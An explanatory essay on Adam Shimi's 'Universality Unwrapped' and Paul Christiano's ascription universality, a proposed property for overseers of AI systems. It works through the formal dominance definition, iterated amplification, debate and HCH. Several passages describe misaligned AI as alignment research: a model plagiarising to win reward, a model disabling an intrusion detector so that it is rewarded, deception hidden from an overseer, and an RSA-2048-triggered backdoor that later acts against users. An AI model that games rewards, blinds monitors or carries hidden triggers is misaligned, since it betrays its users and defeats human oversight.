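# Adam Shimi's "Universality Unwrapped" and the idea of ascription universality

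## The problem Shimi set out to explain

"Universality Unwrapped" is an essay about supervising an AI system that may know things its supervisor does not. Adam Shimi published it on 21 August 2020. He had trained in theoretical computer science and was then moving into AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The essay explains ascription universality, a property that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had proposed in 2019 in *Towards formalizing universality*. An overseer has this property if it is better informed than any computation it oversees, whatever beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to that computation.

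One of Christiano's examples shows why anybody would want such an overseer. A developer trains a model to write original fiction. An overseer scores each story, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The overseer is cleverer than the model. Then the model copies a story from a book the overseer has never read. The story is excellent, so the overseer gives it a high score, and training reinforces the copying. The overseer could have caught it by searching every book, but that search is impractical, and the model didn't need to do one because it started from the book.

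An earlier note, *Informed oversight*, states the problem in general terms. A strong agent B has a utility function U, a numerical measure of what it wants, and rewards a weaker agent A for each output y. B would like its reward to be an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot foresee any errors in it. A's best strategy is then to serve U. B's greater intelligence does not guarantee an efficient estimate, because A may still know a fact that B doesn't, such as where the text of the stolen story came from.

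Plagiarism is a mild harm, but the same thing can happen when a model defends a computer network. The model might find a change that stops the overseer's intrusion detector from detecting attacks. The detector then reports no attack, and the overseer rewards the change. Giving the overseer all the model's data would not help if the overseer cannot infer from it what the model has inferred.

### Overseers made of people and models

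Christiano had particular overseers in mind. One comes from a training proposal called iterated amplification. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its simplest version, in which a human answers questions with the help of a model and can pass subquestions to it. The pair should do better than the model alone, so the model learns to imitate the pair. The human then gets the improved model as an assistant, and the cycle repeats. With infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time, the model would give the same answers as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary, enormous tree of humans who each answer a question by handing parts of it to the people below. In debate, a different proposal, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and the hope is that each will bring up what the other leaves out.

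In both schemes, the overseer is meant to become stronger as the model does. Hubinger notes that in amplification, the human and model together are always at least as strong as the targets the model learns to imitate. The model can still become stronger than those targets if it learns a compressed way of doing the same work, and a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger overseer.

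*Towards formalizing universality* opens with the question of whether a large enough team of humans can understand any reasoning that works, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. Christiano thought that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH is universal. The term "universal" is used by analogy with computing, where a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

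### Why Shimi wrote, and how he read Christiano

Shimi first read Christiano's post after watching a question-and-answer session in which Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, called universality one of the AI safety ideas that excited him most. Hubinger had told Shimi much the same in conversation. Shah had also devoted an issue of the newsletter to Christiano's posts on the subject. Besides that issue and one response by Hubinger, Shimi found almost no discussion of the idea. He found no debate or criticism, and the few comments mostly asked for clarification.

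That count was a little low. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) had questioned whether a tree of humans could reproduce the intuitions of a mathematical genius, and at least one comment under Christiano's own post had challenged the central formula. But Shimi was right that the idea had drawn little attention for something two well-known researchers rated so highly. He blamed the difficulty of the original post, which is dense and has to be read before the later posts make sense. He wrote his essay for people who had not managed to get through it or had no time to try. Christiano, Hubinger, Shah and Jérémy Perret gave him feedback on the essay.

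Shimi himself at first misread the post as presenting a formal property that would guarantee that one system beats others at their own jobs. He came to think that the formal property was the less important half. On his reading, universality is an "open theory problem". An ordinary open problem, such as whether P equals NP, has a precise statement but no answer. An open theory problem doesn't yet have a precise statement either. People have intuitions that seem to belong together, and the task is to find the definition that captures them. Shimi's other examples are goal-directedness and abstraction. For universality, the intuitions are about understanding a computation, which means knowing how it works, why it works and what it will do. On this reading, Christiano's definition, ascription universality, is a first and partial attempt to capture them.

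Christiano's text supports this reading fairly well. He calls his definition preliminary, says he chose an awkward name partly to leave room for better ones, and expects the right version to emerge from trying to use it. But Shimi shifts the emphasis. Christiano starts by asking about two particular schemes, amplification and debate, while Shimi starts from understanding in general and treats the schemes as applications of it. This makes the idea easier to approach and also harder to refute, because a flaw in the definition now counts against only one attempt at the problem.

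### Competitiveness and honesty

Shimi names two benefits of a universal overseer. The first is competitiveness. Safety measures usually have some drawback, and people may not use a safe system that performs much worse than an unsafe one. Shimi argues that if the overseer can work out why an unsafe system does a job well, the overseer can use the same strategy and match its performance. The second benefit is honesty. An overseer that knows everything the model knows, including whatever the model leaves out of its answers, would detect a deception. Shimi adds that researchers who inspect trained networks, or prove theorems about them, need a property to check for, and that universality would be one.

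The two benefits are closely connected, as Christiano's replies to readers' questions about overseers show. An overseer may have to score a proposal whose merits it cannot follow. If it refuses to reward anything it does not understand, training gives the model no incentive to use its extra knowledge for the overseer's benefit, and less cautious developers get better results. If it instead rewards the kinds of action that have turned out well before, a trick that falsifies the overseer's measurements earns as much reward as a real success. An overseer that shares the model's knowledge avoids both problems.

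I would be wrong, however, to treat understanding as the same thing as matching performance at a similar cost.

Anyone can learn in an afternoon how a chess program searches through possible moves, and a patient team could run the same search with pencil and paper, but each move would take lifetimes. Hubinger separates performance competitiveness, which asks whether the finished system is good enough for the uses people have for advanced AI, from training competitiveness, which asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could build it without losing that lead. Shimi claims only performance competitiveness. That still requires speed, because no user would accept that a system matches its rival's performance if it needs a century to find a good move.

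Christiano had considered this, and writes that he is generally interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. He states this as a hope, though, and his definition sets no limit on the overseer's power. An overseer with a trillion times the model's resources would still qualify. Shimi's argument therefore depends on a universal overseer that uses few resources, which universality alone does not guarantee.

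Oversight takes fewer resources if the overseer only scores the model's work during training instead of doing the job itself. The trained model then needs no more resources to run than usual. Christiano reckons that an overseer using ten times the model's resources is practical if it scores fewer than one in ten of the model's actions. The overseer still has to acquire the model's knowledge, and reverse-engineering a trained system may take far more resources than running it.

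### The argument from informed oversight

The plagiarism case is where universality does its clearest work, and Christiano gives a semi-formal argument for it. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. The overseer pays the agent a reward r = 𝔼[U(a)], which is the value that the overseer expects the action to have, given the overseer's own beliefs. Assume also that the agent, faced with two actions, always takes the one with the higher reward. The argument then runs:

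1. The agent chooses action a₁ over action a₂.
2. So a₁ carries the higher reward.
3. Since the reward is the overseer's estimate of U, the overseer expects a₁ to be more valuable than a₂.
4. The overseer is universal from the standpoint of some observer, for instance the developer. This means, roughly, that the observer adopts the overseer's estimates whatever else the observer learns about the beliefs of the overseer and the agent.
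5. So the observer, too, expects a₁ to be the better action.

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument needs step 4. Suppose an original story is worth 6 and a stolen one is worth 0. An overseer that has not read the book scores the original at 6 and the stolen story at 9, so the agent submits the stolen one. Steps 1 to 3 hold, but the argument fails at step 4, because a developer who learns that the model has the book and the overseer does not will no longer accept the 9. A universal overseer would know about the copying because the model does, and would score the stolen story at 0. The agent would then score higher by writing its own.

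This conclusion concerns only what the observer expects, which may turn out to be false, and it ranks the actions without showing that either is good. Even so, Shah found this the most convincing use of universality, because the problem in informed oversight seems to be entirely that the overseer doesn't know what the agent knows.

### What present knowledge leaves out

The assumption that the agent always takes the higher-reward action includes a broader, unstated assumption that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the situations the agent meets after training do not differ from the training situations in any way that changes how it chooses. In Christiano's example of how this can fail, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number made by multiplying two very large primes, and behaves badly from then on. Nobody can show it the factors during training, so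 it earns full reward throughout, but it will act against its users if someone publishes them later.

A universal overseer may not prevent this. Universality covers what the model knows now, and the model hardly "knows" that it will betray anyone when it only has a rule that has not yet been triggered. Discovering the rule is not enough either. A natural remedy is adversarial training, in which a second system looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers then train the misbehaviour away. The second system could understand the rule perfectly and still be unable to produce the input, because that would require factoring the number.

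Christiano gets around this by letting the second system describe a situation instead of constructing it. For example, it could give the overseer a "pseudo-input" describing a world in which the model sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, and the overseer would judge how the model would act there. The descriptions need limits, because no model could behave acceptably in "a world in which the model kills all humans". The method also needs tools that show how the model would act in situations it has never encountered, not only what it currently believes. Shimi's claim that a universal overseer would spot deception is therefore stronger for deception already under way than for deception that waits for a trigger.

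Christiano also hoped to apply universality to HCH itself, because the ideas that spread best in a large enough tree of humans might amount to a malicious computation running on well-meaning people. He proposed a filter, also built from HCH, that would look for the best argument that a record of the tree's work is harmful, judge the record in light of that argument, and withhold the answer if the record fails. A universal filter would know whatever the malicious part "knows" about why its attack should work. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggested a weaker filter that would reject anything it could not understand within a set number of steps. This would require less of the overseer but would also reject sound answers that take too long to follow.

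## How the definition works

To show that an overseer knows everything a program knows, we first have to decide what the program knows, which is difficult because most programs are nothing like a mind. Christiano admits that he has no definition of knowledge or justified belief. He works with beliefs instead, and uses very different rules for attributing them to the overseer and to the program.

### What a computation believes

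Whatever the overseer answers when asked a question counts as its belief. The questions are in some fixed language, such as English with compound terms as long as necessary. If the overseer answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13), then that is its belief. This rule is fair for an overseer because developers can only use what the overseer tells them. It would be a poor way to find out what people believe, since it fails for anyone who lies or speaks only Spanish.

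*Towards formalizing universality* allows many ways of inferring a computation's beliefs, because a program may hide what it has worked out or have no means of answering questions. For example, one can give a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and ask what it must believe to have chosen its move. Perhaps it believes that Black wins a certain line, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (three turns' worth of moves). One could also assume it is trying to play like a human and infer its beliefs about humans.

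Another way to ascribe beliefs is to examine what a program's output depends on. If a program returns 1 for 113,327 and would have returned 0 if that number had been composite, then it in some sense "knows" that 113,327 is prime. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make this precise, because 113,327 could not have been composite, and nobody has a settled way to reason about what would follow if it were. One can also ascribe beliefs to part of a program, such as a routine that arranges data in memory and so has "beliefs" about how the rest of the program will use the data.

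These procedures only determine what the overseer has to compete with, which is every set of beliefs that any reasonable procedure would produce. Nobody has to carry them out. Christiano leaves "reasonable" undefined, which he calls the biggest source of informality in his proposal. His test is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. Shah's example of a failure is crediting a program with knowing Fermat's Last Theorem because it answers "yes" to every question, including whether the theorem is true. Shimi's example is logical omniscience, which means crediting a program with every consequence of the facts it has.

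Shah's case is harmless. Anyone who knows that the program always answers "yes" learns nothing from its answers, so an overseer can ignore them. Logical omniscience, however, would make the definition unusable. A program that stores the axioms of arithmetic would count as believing every theorem that follows from them. All these beliefs would be correct, and no overseer could know them all. The test is meant to exclude ascriptions like this, where the beliefs are accurate because of the ascription procedure rather than anything the program did.

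Shimi tries to clarify "reasonable" with a comparison from literary criticism. Umberto Eco argued in *The Limits of Interpretation* that even if no rule identifies the best readings of a text, we can reject bad ones because they don't fit the text as a whole. Shimi proposes that, similarly, ascribed beliefs should not contradict the computation, should explain it, and should not be stronger than it justifies. Requiring beliefs to fit the computation is enough to rule out some ascriptions. For example, a chess program that believed every consequence of the rules would never throw away a won game, so a program that does so can't have all those beliefs. But a pocket calculator's correct sums never contradict the claim that it believes all the theorems of arithmetic. Only the requirement that beliefs not be too strong excludes this claim, and that requirement is Christiano's hard-work test in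 different words.

One commenter on Christiano's post doubted the whole approach. The commenter argued that deducing beliefs from outputs has the same problem as deducing preferences from outputs, which they had already shown to be impossible in general, even for someone who favours simple explanations. The commenter was almost certainly Stuart Armstrong, who had published that result with Sören Mindermann. Suppose a chess program gives away its queen. We could say that it wants to win but misjudged the position, or that it wants to lose and judged the position perfectly. Both explanations fit the moves, so anyone who picks one is, in the commenter's word, "prescribing" the belief.

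Another reader had asked whether an image converter has a belief about which image format is better, and Christiano's reply also applies to this objection. He considers all reasonable ascriptions of belief, without assuming that there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. The overseer therefore has to do at least as well as the program under both descriptions, as one that misjudged and as one that wanted to lose. Extra ascriptions add little difficulty. For example, crediting an adding program with views on what pleases God makes the overseer's task no harder, because the program did no work that would make those views accurate. So Armstrong's result adds ascriptions to consider but does not defeat the definition, though the definition still depends on the word "reasonable", which nobody has defined.

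Maggie Hayes wanted to drop the word "belief". In *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, Hayes counted 60 uses of it in Christiano's post and argued that they did not all refer to the same thing. Hayes replaced it with "action-shaping intelligible information", meaning a list of factual sentences that determine what a system does. To keep irrelevant facts off the list, Hayes required that the facts cause the action, but left the theory of causation open. Hayes conceded that the new wording is more cumbersome. It also does not close the main gap, since "which facts caused this action?" is about as hard to answer as "which beliefs is it reasonable to ascribe?". The formula for comparing two sets of beliefs, given below, is the same in both versions.

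### An overseer for each computation

No fixed overseer can be universal, because some program will always have more sophisticated beliefs than it does. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, written A[C], with one member for each computation C.

In his first draft, Shimi took this to mean that the overseer's algorithm changes from one computation to the next. Christiano corrected him, explaining that the algorithm stays fixed and the overseer's resources change. If the algorithm could change freely, universality would mean only that every computation has some overseer that understands it, and nobody would know how to find the right one. A fixed algorithm has to be able to understand every computation, given enough resources. Similarly, an accounting firm audits a corner shop and a bank by the same principles but assigns more hours to the bank.

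In what Christiano calls the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so two equally complex computations get the same overseer. He hopes, for example, that a debate of n rounds between perfect debaters would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of "alternation". A question like "is there a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a further move that wins?" has this pattern, and each switch between "there is" and "whatever" adds a round. In the practical case, the overseer also gets C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might both have access to the network's weights and activations (its learned parameters and internal signals) throughout training.

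In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how much simpler than the overseer a computation has to be for the overseer to dominate it. Christiano's targets were modest. For max-HCH, a version of HCH with access to perfect optimisation, he hoped that a tree with budget kn would dominate one with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1.

Shimi sees a trade-off between the two cases. An idealised overseer would work for whole classes of computation at once, but a computation is much easier to understand when the overseer has access to it. Christiano doesn't expect any practical scheme to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He preferred to study the idealised case first, which postpones the question of whether shared weights or interpretability tools can replace perfect optimisation.

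### Comparing two sets of beliefs

No agent could have a more accurate estimate of every quantity than another agent, even if it knew everything the other knows and more. This rules out the obvious definition of being better informed. Suppose a die has landed on 5. Two people have not seen it, and one of them learns, correctly, that it landed on more than 3. Her probability that it landed on 6 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, while the other person's stays at 1/6. It did not land on 6, so the better-informed person has the worse estimate.

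Christiano's alternative is to ask whom a third party would trust. He represents each set of beliefs as an expectation function, which is a table giving an estimate of every quantity. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, dominates another, 𝔼², from the standpoint of an observer 𝔼 if the equation below is true whichever bounded quantity X one picks, and whichever property Φ one picks from those that count as "nice":

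𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is the quantity in question. "Bounded" means that it stays within fixed limits, so that its average exists.
- 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X.
- 𝔼²[X] is the estimate of X that some reasonable procedure ascribes to the computation.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a statement about the two tables that the observer learns is true.
- The vertical bar means "given that".
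- 𝔼[…] is the observer's own estimate of whatever stands inside the brackets.

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects the overseer's estimate to be. Dominance means the two are always equal.

Suppose X is 1 if someone has tampered with a security camera and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of X is a probability. The overseer's estimate is about 0.7 and the computation's is about 0.2. Let Φ be the statement "the overseer's estimate is between 0.69 and 0.71, and the computation's is between 0.19 and 0.21". Given Φ, the right side has to lie between 0.69 and 0.71. For dominance to hold, the left side must too, so the observer has to answer about 0.7. If the observer answers 0.5, they think the computation's estimate reflects something the overseer missed, and dominance fails.

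An answer of 0.7 from the observer passes only one test. Suppose she also learns that the computation puts 0.9 on a technician having opened the camera's casing that morning. If this moves her to 0.8, dominance fails again, because a dominant overseer would have taken the technician into account before arriving at 0.7. Φ ranges over so many statements because dominance requires that nothing the observer could learn from the computation's table give her a reason to depart from the overseer's estimate.

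Shah pointed out that the formula requires the observer to prefer the overseer's estimates to her own, as well as to the computation's. If she learns only that the overseer's estimate of X is about 0.7, her own estimate becomes about 0.7, whatever she thought before. Christiano accepts that this requires slightly more than he set out to define.

The observer usually doesn't know what is in the tables, so her trust in them depends partly on how she thinks they were produced. If one program reaches its estimates by a long calculation and another produces the same estimates because somebody typed in a guess that happened to be right, she may trust only the first. Dominance therefore depends on how the two sets of beliefs are described as well as on the numbers in them.

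A[C] epistemically dominates C if the beliefs A[C] states when answering questions dominate every set of beliefs that one can reasonably ascribe to C. The family is ascription universal if this holds for every C.

Hubinger worded the property differently in *Nuances with ascription universality*. In his version, a system qualifies if its explicit beliefs hold as much information, relative to what we now know, as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. This compares a system's explicit beliefs only with other beliefs ascribed to the same system, so the property is closer to honesty than to being well informed. In October 2019 a reader asked, in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, whether a light-sensitive streetlight would qualify. When the lamp is on, the streetlight "believes" that it is dark, and it has no other beliefs to find. It therefore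 seems to qualify, although it would make a very poor overseer. Christiano still thought that Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run, though a little harder to use in the arguments about amplification. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano's colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure".

### What the observer may learn

Christiano describes a "nice" property as something like "simple to define and open in the product topology". Roughly, a property of the tables is open if, whenever it holds, someone could confirm it by reading finitely many entries to finitely many decimal places. For example, the property that the overseer's estimate is between 0.69 and 0.71 is open, but the property that it is exactly 0.7 is not, because no matter how many decimals someone has read, the next could be different.

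Shimi devotes an appendix to this phrase. He treats Φ as a function that takes the two tables and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. He suggests that Christiano meant "continuous" where he wrote "open", citing a later remark in which Christiano mentions continuity. He concludes from this reading that a nice property depends on only finitely many entries, so it represents information someone could give to the observer.

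Neither of them mentions that this change leaves the definition with almost no content. Suppose that the entries may be any real numbers. Then any pair of tables can be turned into any other by changing the entries gradually. (In topological terms, the space of tables is connected.) A continuous Φ cannot jump along the way, and it can only be 0 or 1, so it never changes. It must therefore return the same answer for every pair of tables. If that answer is "false", the observer can never learn Φ. If it is "true", learning Φ tells her nothing, and the formula reduces to 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]].

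That condition is very weak. An overseer that only repeated the observer's present estimates would meet it for every X, whatever the computation had found. The observer who answered 0.5 about the camera could pass too, since the statement that made her fail is no longer allowed. Admitting only tables that obey the laws of probability doesn't help, at least for ordinary unconditional estimates, because a weighted average of two such tables also obeys them, so the slide still works.

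Christiano was probably applying "open" to the set of table pairs for which Φ is true, in which case the camera example holds. Shimi's reading fails when estimates can be any real number, but it works if every estimate is rounded, say to a whole percentage. The tables then change only in jumps, so a continuous Φ can tell them apart, and each such Φ depends on finitely many entries, as Shimi's intuition about finite information suggests.

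The open reading also has a problem, which Christiano partly foresaw, when X concerns the overseer's own behaviour. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that the estimate is below 0.5 knows that X is 1, so she cannot agree with the overseer. If she is certain from the start that the estimate is not below 0.5, she knows that X is 0 and again disagrees. No overseer can dominate anything while such quantities are allowed. Shimi's version avoids the paradox only because it requires so little. A finished definition would have to exclude these quantities or require only approximate agreement, and Christiano said he wasn't sure he had exactly the right property.

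### Whose trust counts

Everything in the definition is relative to the observer, which bothered Shimi at first because the observer might be stupid, or just not clever enough to see what is wrong. Christiano's defence is that people worry about AI because they have an argument that something bad will happen. If they come to expect that no computation will trick the overseer, that argument is no longer convincing, even though bad things may still happen. Shimi first took this to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as humans can't see it, even if they could see it by being smarter or more thorough, and he disagreed "wholeheartedly".

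Hubinger partly persuaded Shimi by pointing out that the observer's trust has to survive any finite information about the beliefs of both the overseer and the computation. This is a much stronger requirement than not noticing a danger at first glance. Shimi concluded that if the trust does survive, no amount of research would turn up convincing evidence of the risk. He still wasn't sure this was enough, since it depends on who the observer is, but the idea no longer seemed trivially wrong to him.

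Shimi's remaining doubt is justified, and his summary of Hubinger's answer is too generous. Φ covers only information about the two tables. If a chemist discovers next year that a compound is poisonous, that is a fact about the world, and the definition does not guarantee that the observer would still trust the overseer after learning it. The condition also requires only that the observer would go on trusting the overseer, not that she would be right to. For example, someone who believes a fortune-teller completely, whatever she hears about anyone else's opinions, satisfies the formula with the fortune-teller as overseer.

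Wei Dai asked Christiano what it means to "expect" that a computation will not trick the overseer, and whether it just means a probability above one half. Christiano replied that it is stronger than any fixed probability. If the computation is scheming and the overseer can't tell, the observer does not treat the scheming as evidence that anything bad is about to happen. The computation may still succeed by luck, if it makes an assumption that looks silly to the overseer but turns out to be true. If someone searches through many computations for a lucky one, Christiano would apply universality to the whole process, including the search.

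Dominance also fails when the observer knows something the overseer doesn't. Suppose she tosses a coin, sees heads and tells nobody. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Her estimate of X is 1, but she expects the overseer's to be 0.5, so dominance fails even though the coin has nothing to do with the computation. To be universal for an observer, an overseer must know everything she knows. Christiano says that a debate with himself as judge might be universal from his perspective, but one with Alice as judge cannot be unless he believes that she knows everything he does.

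A reader proposed a repair: tell the observer the overseer's estimate first, and require only that learning more about the two tables does not change her mind. This deals with the coin, because she is certain of heads throughout. Christiano answered with a counterexample, illustrated here with invented numbers. The first envelope contains £20 and the second £80. The overseer and the computation both know this, but the observer does not. She knows that X is the amount in the second envelope, while the overseer has no idea which envelope X refers to and so estimates £50. When she hears this estimate, she also settles on £50, because she has no reason to think either envelope contains more. She then learns that the computation's table gives £80 for the second envelope, and changes her estimate to £80. The repaired condition fails, although the overseer knew as much about the envelopes as the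 computation did.

Christiano thought that the dependence on an observer would, in practice, limit the conclusions people could draw without making them useless. Google's engineers might come to believe that their AI serves its users well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree, as can happen with any product. He was less comfortable with schemes that limit what the humans inside the overseer can read. Such an overseer lacks some of what people know, so it can be universal only for an observer who knows less than people do. Wei Dai saw no reason why that observer's confidence should reassure anybody else. Christiano answered that a person who learned "if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect this AI to be safe" ought to be fairly happy, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted. He admitted that a good definition shouldn't lead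 to sentences like that one. He hoped that a better definition would not need an observer, probably because it would directly specify what makes a belief justified. But philosophers had worked on very similar questions for a long time without getting far enough for his purposes, and he saw no immediate way to make progress.

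## Whether any overseer could meet the definition

Dominance can be hard to achieve even over a computation whose methods nobody understands, because the observer may still trust its results. *Towards formalizing universality* uses an example to answer the argument that the overseer can ignore any method the observer doesn't expect to be accurate, and can presumably just use any method she trusts. The example is a program that searches for other programs. It takes a set of labelled images, tries simple programs until one of them labels the images well, and runs that program on a new image. The observer may have no idea how the chosen program works, but she still expects its label to be right because it has been right so often before.

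The observer's trust extends beyond the label. A simple classifier may "believe" that the new image contains a particular curve common in pictures of dogs. A more sophisticated one may draw a long chain of conclusions about the scene from premises supported by its success on the old images. The observer has some reason to expect these conclusions to be true as well, so an overseer that only copies the label does not dominate the program.

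Christiano suspected that this pattern of finding a program that works and then using it somewhere new might be the only one that matters. He kept the definition general because such a search can be hidden inside a larger computation, and because he saw no easy way to simplify the definition by narrowing it.

### Four computations that are hard to dominate

Christiano tried the idea on four cases in a discussion he calls "extremely informal". In the first three, a program C searches for a smaller program f that correctly answers a set of historical questions, then uses f to answer new ones. Shimi notes that these cases differ only in the kind of f the search favours. HCH is the overseer, but on Shimi's reading any strong Bayesian could fill the role, meaning a reasoner that gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it correctly in light of evidence. The overseer can see f and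 the historical questions.

The easiest case is deduction, where f combines the facts in a question with some axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", and reaches an answer in a few logical steps. The overseer can follow the same steps and check how well the axioms account for the historical data. Suppose it initially gives the axiom about Bob a one in a thousand chance of being true, and the data show that Bob twitched during 16 of 20 bluffs. If he twitches on 80% of bluffs when the axiom is true and on 20% when it is false, this record is about 17 million times more likely if the axiom is true. The odds in the axiom's favour become roughly 17,000 to 1. The overseer can then follow f's reasoning from the axiom to the rest of f's conclusions.

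This works because the overseer ends up with the same grounds for trusting f as the observer. If f also contains an axiom that played no part in any historical answer, the data give neither the overseer nor the observer a reason to believe it. Problems arise when the axioms use concepts that the overseer doesn't have.

That problem is central to the second case, in which f answers questions by simulating physics. It sets up a physical situation, uses a model of how matter moves to predict what happens next, and reads the answer off the result. The overseer can again check that the model fits the data, and can run it. But if f simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, the overseer can learn where every atom will be in an hour and still not know that Alice is about to sack Bob. Christiano admits it is unclear whether a reasonable procedure would credit f with beliefs about Alice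 and Bob, but assumes for the sake of argument that one would.

To match those beliefs, the overseer has to search for a "bridging hypothesis", a proposed translation between low-level physical facts and high-level ones, such as "this cluster of atoms is Alice, and these pressure waves are her voice". The overseer can test a translation against high-level facts it already has. If the data record that Alice left at nine o'clock, the cluster identified as Alice should be in the doorway at nine, which rules out a translation that identifies a chair as Alice. The overseer can also test whether the translation is consistent with common knowledge about people, such as that Alice can't be in two places at once.

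Christiano hopes that finding the translation is not much harder than finding the physics was. To answer questions about people, f must turn the questions into arrangements of atoms and turn the result back into answers, so it must already contain part of the translation. However, that part only has to cover the historical questions. If those were all about where people were standing, f would have to recognise bodies but not intentions. Two translations can also fit the data equally well. One might read Alice's opinion of Bob from her brain and the other from what she says aloud. If she never lies in the historical data, both give the same answers there, and the data can't show which is right.

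Shimi is more confident. He argues that every coherent bridging hypothesis that explains f's predictions corresponds to a reasonable ascription of beliefs, so an overseer that can search through these hypotheses would dominate all of those beliefs. But finding all the translations doesn't guarantee that the overseer weighs them well. Once Alice lies, the two translations disagree, and the overseer can give only one estimate of what she thinks of Bob. It dominates both sets of beliefs only if the observer, knowing what each translation implies, would still settle on the overseer's estimate.

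### A method no person would use

In the third case, f reasons in a way that is foreign to people. It forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large square table of numbers. Each row and the column with the same number stand for an uncertain statement. The entry where row 5 meets column 8 represents the probability that statements 5 and 8 are both true, and the top-left entry represents the probability that the market will rise. The entries must therefore fit together in certain ways. For instance, if statements 5 and 8 together imply statement 9, the entry for 5 and 8 cannot be larger than the entry for 5 and 9. Among the tables that respect such limits, f picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and reports its top-left entry as the forecast.

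The overseer can easily learn that these forecasts are good. But f's table also has rows for many other statements, one of which might be that a large bank is about to fail, and no label shows which row that is. An overseer that only repeats the market forecast misses the information about the bank.

Christiano says there is a kind of argument for why tables chosen this way should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think the overseer can depend on it. Finding the argument is an extra problem that may be much harder than finding f, and a version people could follow may be much longer than f itself. He therefore wants the overseer to infer what the rows mean from the fact that f works.

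The inference relies on simplicity. The overseer could accept two separate facts, that f's limits make sense if the rows have certain meanings and that f happens to forecast well. Or it could accept a single fact about the world, that tables with larger determinants describe the real situation better when the rows have those meanings. The single fact explains both why the limits make sense and why the forecasts come true. Suppose the two separate facts take 60 binary digits to write down, the single fact takes 40, and each extra digit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. The single fact then starts out about a million times likelier. Accepting it gives the overseer a reason to believe what the table implies about the bank.

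Those numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the comparison gives this result for real programs. Christiano hopes that the unified explanation is favored exactly when people would, on reflection, believe that the table captures reality. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to it. If the separate facts were shorter to write down, the overseer would trust the market forecast and learn nothing about the bank.

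### A process that designs another

In the fourth case, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoning process g, and g is used after little or no testing, so there is no long record of success to learn from. People do this when they write software. For example, someone who builds an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs a proof checker has approved expects its theorems to be true before it has produced any. Similarly, a trained agent might begin with strategies that worked in training and later reason its way to new ones. Shimi finds this the most interesting of the four cases.

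The overseer can't use g's record, but it can use f's. If it already dominates f, it knows whatever f knows about why g should work. It then faces the original problem with g in place of f, and with f's knowledge added to its own. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and "much more worried" about opaque programs that just work.

His argument has the form of a mathematical induction, so every step has to hold. The argument could fail if the overseer's way of dominating f depended on details of what the observer knew at the start. Small errors could also build up, since a real overseer would presumably satisfy the dominance condition only approximately. If it had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each new process, the chance of at least one mistake after 50 generations would be about 40%.

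### Does every good method have an explanation?

Shimi draws a stronger conclusion from the image classifier than Christiano does. He reasons that if a heuristic works, it must work for reasons, that these reasons correspond to beliefs, and that a universal overseer must therefore understand how the heuristic works. He acknowledges that this relies on the conjecture "that every good heuristic admits a simple enough explanation", which he believes but does not argue for.

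Christiano does not expect all good reasoning strategies to have "clean understandable arguments in their favor". He chose the table of probabilities, which does have such an argument, because it is easy to picture a debate judge who doesn't know the argument and still seems universal. That judge represents an overseer facing a method that has no such argument. He expects that even the table's success would be largely an empirical fact, beyond anything simple theorems could establish.

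So Shimi and Christiano disagree about something that matters to the definition, although Shimi doesn't present it as a disagreement. If Shimi is wrong about heuristics, his argument that universality requires real understanding fails. Christiano's approach could still work, because his overseer needs to know what f's internal numbers refer to and that they are reliable, but not why they are reliable, just as an engineer can use a table of steel strengths without knowing metallurgy. But Christiano's approach also depends on a conjecture, that the simplest account of a program's success will usually be correct and that the overseer can find it. A related assumption, the "no-coincidence principle", appears in the later work of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

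### Candidates and costs

Christiano lists several overseers that might be universal if they had perfect optimisation. Besides debate and max-HCH, he suggests using HCH both to find the most informative advice for a given question, among all advice about as long as the description of C, and to answer the question using that advice. He doesn't think any of these would work if the humans inside had to read arbitrarily complex material, because some of it would probably make them behave badly. Their inputs would have to be simple enough for people to handle sensibly, but rich enough for the whole system to remain universal. He writes that none of his practical versions is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

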